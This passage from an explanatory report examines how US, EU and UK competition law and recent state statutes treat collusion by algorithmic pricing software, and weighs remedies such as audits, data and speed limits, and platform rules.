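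Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, write that the Supreme Court might have to resolve a potential conflict between the Third Circuit's ruling and the Ninth Circuit's earlier ruling in *Gibson*. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026, before the Third Circuit ruled. The two rulings conflict less than their opposite outcomes suggest, because the Ninth Circuit did not rule on an alleged agreement among hotels, and the case before it included no allegation of pooled data.

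Pooled data increasingly determines which of these cases can proceed. Holland & Knight (2026) describe an emerging consensus that claims can survive if competitors gave the supplier sensitive private information and the supplier pooled it to recommend prices. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* adds that courts look for reciprocity, meaning each firm knew its own data influenced its rivals' recommended prices.

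According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the US antitrust agencies had argued for a broader rule, under which a supplier can invite competitors to act together and a competitor can accept by signing up for the supplier's software. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* objects that *Gibson* exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny although experts agree that such software can raise prices. Even the broader rule would not reach two firms that built their programs separately.

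### RealPage and the new state laws

The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 over software that recommends rents to landlords. RealPage settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge in North Carolina has approved the settlement, as WSOC-TV reported. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the terms:

- *Setting rents.* With limited exceptions, the software may not use private data from competing landlords when it recommends a rent.
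- *Training.* RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases.
- *Price limits.* If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day, the limits must be the same for increases and decreases.
- *Overrides.* RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation or reward them for accepting one.

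A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. The settlement binds only RealPage, and its data restrictions still allow the software to use rents that competitors advertise publicly. Sellers in the standard simulation see only each other's posted prices, so a similar restriction would not have affected what they learned.

California has a broader law, in force since January 1, 2026, that covers any "common pricing algorithm". The statute, as quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, defines this as a method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to influence prices. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2025), the law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone else into adopting the algorithm's recommendations.

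A program that only one firm uses falls outside this definition. A learning program that two firms license could fall within it even if it uses only public prices, but the firms would break the law only if there was also a conspiracy or coercion. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* gives this as a reason to doubt that the law extends much beyond what was already illegal. Legislators dropped an early draft's ban on algorithms that rely on competitors' private data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025).

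The procedural changes may matter more. Plaintiffs in California now need only make a conspiracy plausible, without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. This could bring more cases about learning programs to the stage where plaintiffs can demand to see the software, although they would still have to prove a conspiracy to win. Alston & Bird (2025) report that a companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million.

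New York goes further, but only for housing. Under a law that took effect on December 15, 2025, a landlord makes an unlawful agreement by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". This essentially means collecting data from several landlords, processing it and recommending rents or lease terms. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another, because using the software counts as the agreement. Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) describes the law as the first by a state against setting rents by algorithm, and its enforcement as uncertain. The law would probably not cover a landlord whose own program learned from public listings.

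### Collective dominance in the EU

Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits abuse of a dominant position and does not require an agreement. Several firms can hold such a position together. In guidelines dated September 3, 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that this *collective dominance* can arise from tacit coordination alone. It looks at four conditions:

1. The firms can reach a common understanding of how to coordinate, for example on a price.
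2. Each can see whether the others are keeping to it.
3. A credible deterrent gives each firm a reason not to deviate.
4. Outside competitors and customers cannot undermine the result.

The Commission expects that growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of this kind. It warns that algorithms supplied by platforms or third parties may help even dissimilar firms to coordinate, and that AI may make it easier for firms to monitor one another. The first warning concerns shared software, but the four conditions do not exclude programs that learned independently.

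The third condition raises the same dispute as the experiments. The Commission does not have to prove that any firm made a threat or retaliated, and the prospect of a return to normal competition may be deterrent enough, but a firm must not gain by deviating. Two sellers that use win-stay-lose-shift would meet this condition. For most Q-learning pairs, the answer would depend on whether the test used a one-period price cut or the best possible plan for deviating. A defendant could use the best-response calculation to argue that its prices were high only because its program had learned badly.

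Even if the Commission established collective dominance, it would have to prove abuse, because holding a dominant position is lawful. The guidelines deal with conduct that excludes competitors, and two sellers that keep their prices high do not exclude anyone. Article 102 also prohibits unfair prices. The most common price in the 2020 experiment, 1.78, is about 21 percent above the competitive price, but authorities have usually brought unfair-pricing cases over much larger excesses, such as drug prices that rose by several hundred percent.

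Independent learners could therefore face enforcement under the guidelines, but the guidelines do not make their high prices illegal. The Commission acknowledges that it has rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination.

### The United Kingdom's other route

Chapter I of the Competition Act 1998, which contains British cartel law, follows the same model as Article 101. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Trod, a company that sold posters and frames on Amazon, for agreeing with a competitor not to undercut each other. The two used repricing software to carry out the agreement. The case was straightforward because people had made the agreement before the software applied it.

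The CMA can also investigate a whole market under the Enterprise Act 2002 without showing that anyone broke the law. If features of the market, including the conduct of sellers, harm competition, it can order changes. Germany gave its competition authority a comparable power in 2023. These powers could cover high prices set by two independent programs, whether those prices come from punishment or from poor learning. The powers do not lead to fines for past prices, and the investigations are slow, so they are better suited to fixing a persistent problem than to deterring firms in advance.

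The table shows how far each rule extends.

| Rule | Competitors that share software | Independent programs that learn to punish |
|---|---|---|
| US Sherman Act, Section 1 | Covered if the competitors agreed; pooled private data helps to show this | Not covered without evidence of agreement |
| RealPage settlement | Binds RealPage only | Not covered |
| California § 16729 | Covered if there is conspiracy or coercion | Not covered without conspiracy or coercion |
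| New York § 340-b | Covered for housing rents | Probably not covered |
| EU Article 101 and UK Chapter I | Covered if there is an agreement or concerted practice | Not covered without one |
| EU Article 102 | Possible through collective dominance, if there is also abuse | Possible on the same terms |
| UK market investigations | Covered, without fines | Covered, without fines |

### Banning the pricing rule itself

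Harrington argues that the law should prohibit certain pricing programs instead of requiring an agreement. Courts focus on communication between people because they cannot observe the strategies in managers' heads, but they can inspect a program's strategy. Turner's objection is also much weaker for programs, because a firm can comply by replacing the program.

Harrington proposes using experiments to identify which properties to prohibit. Researchers would build simulated markets in which learning programs sometimes collude and sometimes compete. They would look for properties that appear only in programs that collude, then prevent programs from learning rules with those properties and check whether prices fall. A court could test a firm's program by feeding it data, such as a rival's price cut, and observing its response.

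The most serious difficulty with a ban is that no known property cleanly separates programs that punish rivals from programs that compete with them. A program that matches a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival, competing for customers, or both. A broad ban would discourage firms from responding to lower prices, which is how competition usually benefits customers. But a narrow ban, such as one on permanent retaliation, would miss most of what Q-learning sellers do.

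When sellers charge high prices without effectively deterring price cuts, the legal outcome depends on the test. Many Q-learning sellers would fail a test of whether a simple price cut provokes a costly response, even though a rival with a better plan could exploit them. Frick's sellers trained with proximal policy optimisation would pass, because they did not respond to their rivals at all. Harrington would not call these sellers collusive, so his ban would deliberately leave their high prices alone.

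### Audits and liability for the firm

Requiring sellers to pass the regret audit that Hartline and colleagues designed would avoid this problem. The audit holds rivals' prices fixed, so it can detect excessive prices whether or not a threat of punishment sustains them. Of the proposals that target sellers directly, this one depends least on whether deterrence is real.

A mandatory audit would also change what competition law requires of firms. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that even a monopolist may lawfully charge monopoly prices if it did nothing improper to gain or keep its position. A mandatory audit could penalise a small seller for failing to undercut its competitor. That is closer to price regulation than to a ban on collusion, and it would require new legislation. The audit also needs a lot of data and has difficulty with uncertain costs, which would add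 to the burden. It could work better as a voluntary safe harbour, where a firm that passes gains some protection from investigation and one that fails is not automatically penalised.

Another approach is to hold firms responsible for how their agents price, even if no manager intended or knew of the result. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, argued in 2017 that firms must build pricing algorithms that cannot collude. Strict liability would give firms a reason to test their software and demand guarantees from suppliers.

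But a firm cannot fully test for collusion on its own, because the outcome depends on its competitors' programs. Prices fell sharply when trained sellers met new rivals, but a program that competed in every test might still settle on high prices with a particular rival. It is also unclear which firm should pay, because the seller that keeps prices high may not be the one that profits, as Lee found with language models.

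Liability for collusion would cover high prices that are not sustained by deterrence only if the law also redefined collusion. Liability for high prices themselves would cover these cases, but it would raise the same objection as a mandatory audit.

### Limits on inputs and speed

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* discusses restrictions on what data pricing algorithms may use and how often they may change prices. A ban on using competitors' private data is the easiest to justify, and the RealPage settlement already imposes one on a single supplier. Such a ban does not cover programs that learn from public prices.

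A ban on using rivals' public prices would prevent sellers from responding to cheaper competitors. It would also remove the most direct way to punish a price cut. However, Courthoud's sellers kept prices high even without seeing their rivals' prices, so the ban would work poorly if high prices do not depend on the threat of punishment.

Slowing price changes gives an undercutter more time to profit before its rival can respond. In the two-price market, suppose the rival needs n periods to respond and then prices low permanently. The undercutter gains 0.0304 in each of the first n periods and loses 0.1146 in every later one. The threat still deters if

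0.0304 × (1 − δⁿ) < 0.1146 × δⁿ, which means δⁿ > 0.21.

At the simulation's discount factor of 0.95, the threat of punishment still deters a firm if the rival waits up to 30 periods to respond. If the firm discounts at 5 percent a year, the rival could wait about 32 years. By this calculation, limiting sellers to one price change a day would hardly weaken a credible threat, although real markets change long before 32 years pass and a firm may doubt a threat so distant.

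A speed limit would do more to slow learning. At one price a day, the 1.5 million periods of the standard simulation would take about 4,100 years, and even the 5,000 periods of proximal policy optimisation would take nearly 14. Firms could get around this by training their programs in a simulation. A common speed limit would also remove the advantage a seller gets from responding faster than its rivals. In Brown and MacKay's model, that advantage raises prices without collusion.

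The drawback is that prices would adjust more slowly when demand or costs change. Austria tries to reduce this problem by restricting how often petrol stations may raise prices while letting them cut prices at any time. If sellers punish price cuts, such a rule could backfire, because a price war lasts longer when prices cannot rise again quickly, and the seller that started it loses more.

### Changing what undercutting earns

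Online platforms can reward price cuts by deciding which sellers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules for doing this, in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers.

The simplest rule shows customers only the cheapest offer. If both sellers in the standard market charged the monopoly price and the platform picked one at random to show, each would earn about 0.27 per period on average. A seller that cut its price very slightly would be shown to every customer and earn about 0.53, roughly double. Under ordinary demand, the best price cut would raise its profit by about a fifth.

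Patient sellers could still collude. If a price war reduced profits almost to zero, permanent retaliation would deter undercutting at any discount factor above about one half, and the simulation uses 0.95. Johnson and colleagues therefore also consider rules that depend on past prices. Under these rules, a seller that cuts its price can keep its prominent position for longer, so a rival cannot immediately win back customers by matching the cut. This raises the reward for undercutting and weakens the punishment. In their simulations, the gains sometimes required such rules, which deliberately treat sellers unequally.

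These rules do not require anyone to prove collusion, and they should help even if deterrence is not real, because a learning program is more likely to find a larger reward. They would not help with programs that have stopped experimenting. The main objection is that the platform has its own interests. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale may prefer higher prices, and one that sells its own products may favour them. Customers also lose variety when the platform hides a product that some would have preferred. The rules work only where a platform controls what customers see, which excludes petrol stations.

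Banerjee's *Combating Algorithmic Collusion* (2023) also proposes intervening in the market instead of regulating the programs, and it targets sellers that use deep learning. An intervention's success against one kind of learner is limited evidence that it would work against others. Only one of Frick's two deep learning methods produced any punishment, so making retaliation harder would have little effect on the other.

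### Should authorities act now?

In the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues argue that competition agencies have no reason yet to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except those that carry out a cartel agreement or were designed to collude. Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter to firms. The experiments also require competitors to start using the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and available prices. Firms would have little reason to accept this, since the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried outperformed Q-learning. They conclude that so much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement, which the law already prohibits.

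This is a strong argument against treating the standard simulation as a forecast. It also gives investigators evidence to look for, such as messages in which competitors agree on a program, its settings or a launch date.

It is less convincing as a reason to think existing law is sufficient. A common supplier could give competitors the same program and default settings without any contact between them, and under *Gibson*, independently choosing the same supplier is not an agreement. High prices also don't always require such close matching, since Siegieda found them among many sellers with unequal memory. Language models don't need long training in the market, although most of those Tran and Yu tested did not punish price cuts.

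Calvano and colleagues argue that pricing programs give authorities more reason to worry about tacit collusion. Authorities have tolerated it partly because they believed that it was rare among people and that prohibiting it would catch too many innocent firms. If programs make it more common, the risk of tolerating it grows relative to the risk of catching innocent firms. Their experiments make this concern reasonable but do not show how often programs collude in real markets. The German petrol study gives some support, although it cannot distinguish the effects of independent learning from those of a shared supplier.

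A broad ban that discouraged all automatic pricing could prevent price cuts as well as increases. Musolff found that repricing tools lowered prices on Amazon before resetting rules pushed some of them back up.

The evidence better supports measures that do not depend on why prices are high. Authorities could require firms in concentrated markets to keep copies of their pricing programs, record who supplied them and log the data the programs used. These records would help prove an ordinary cartel. Where there was none, an investigator could run the programs against each other and measure how much a firm would have earned by cutting its price.
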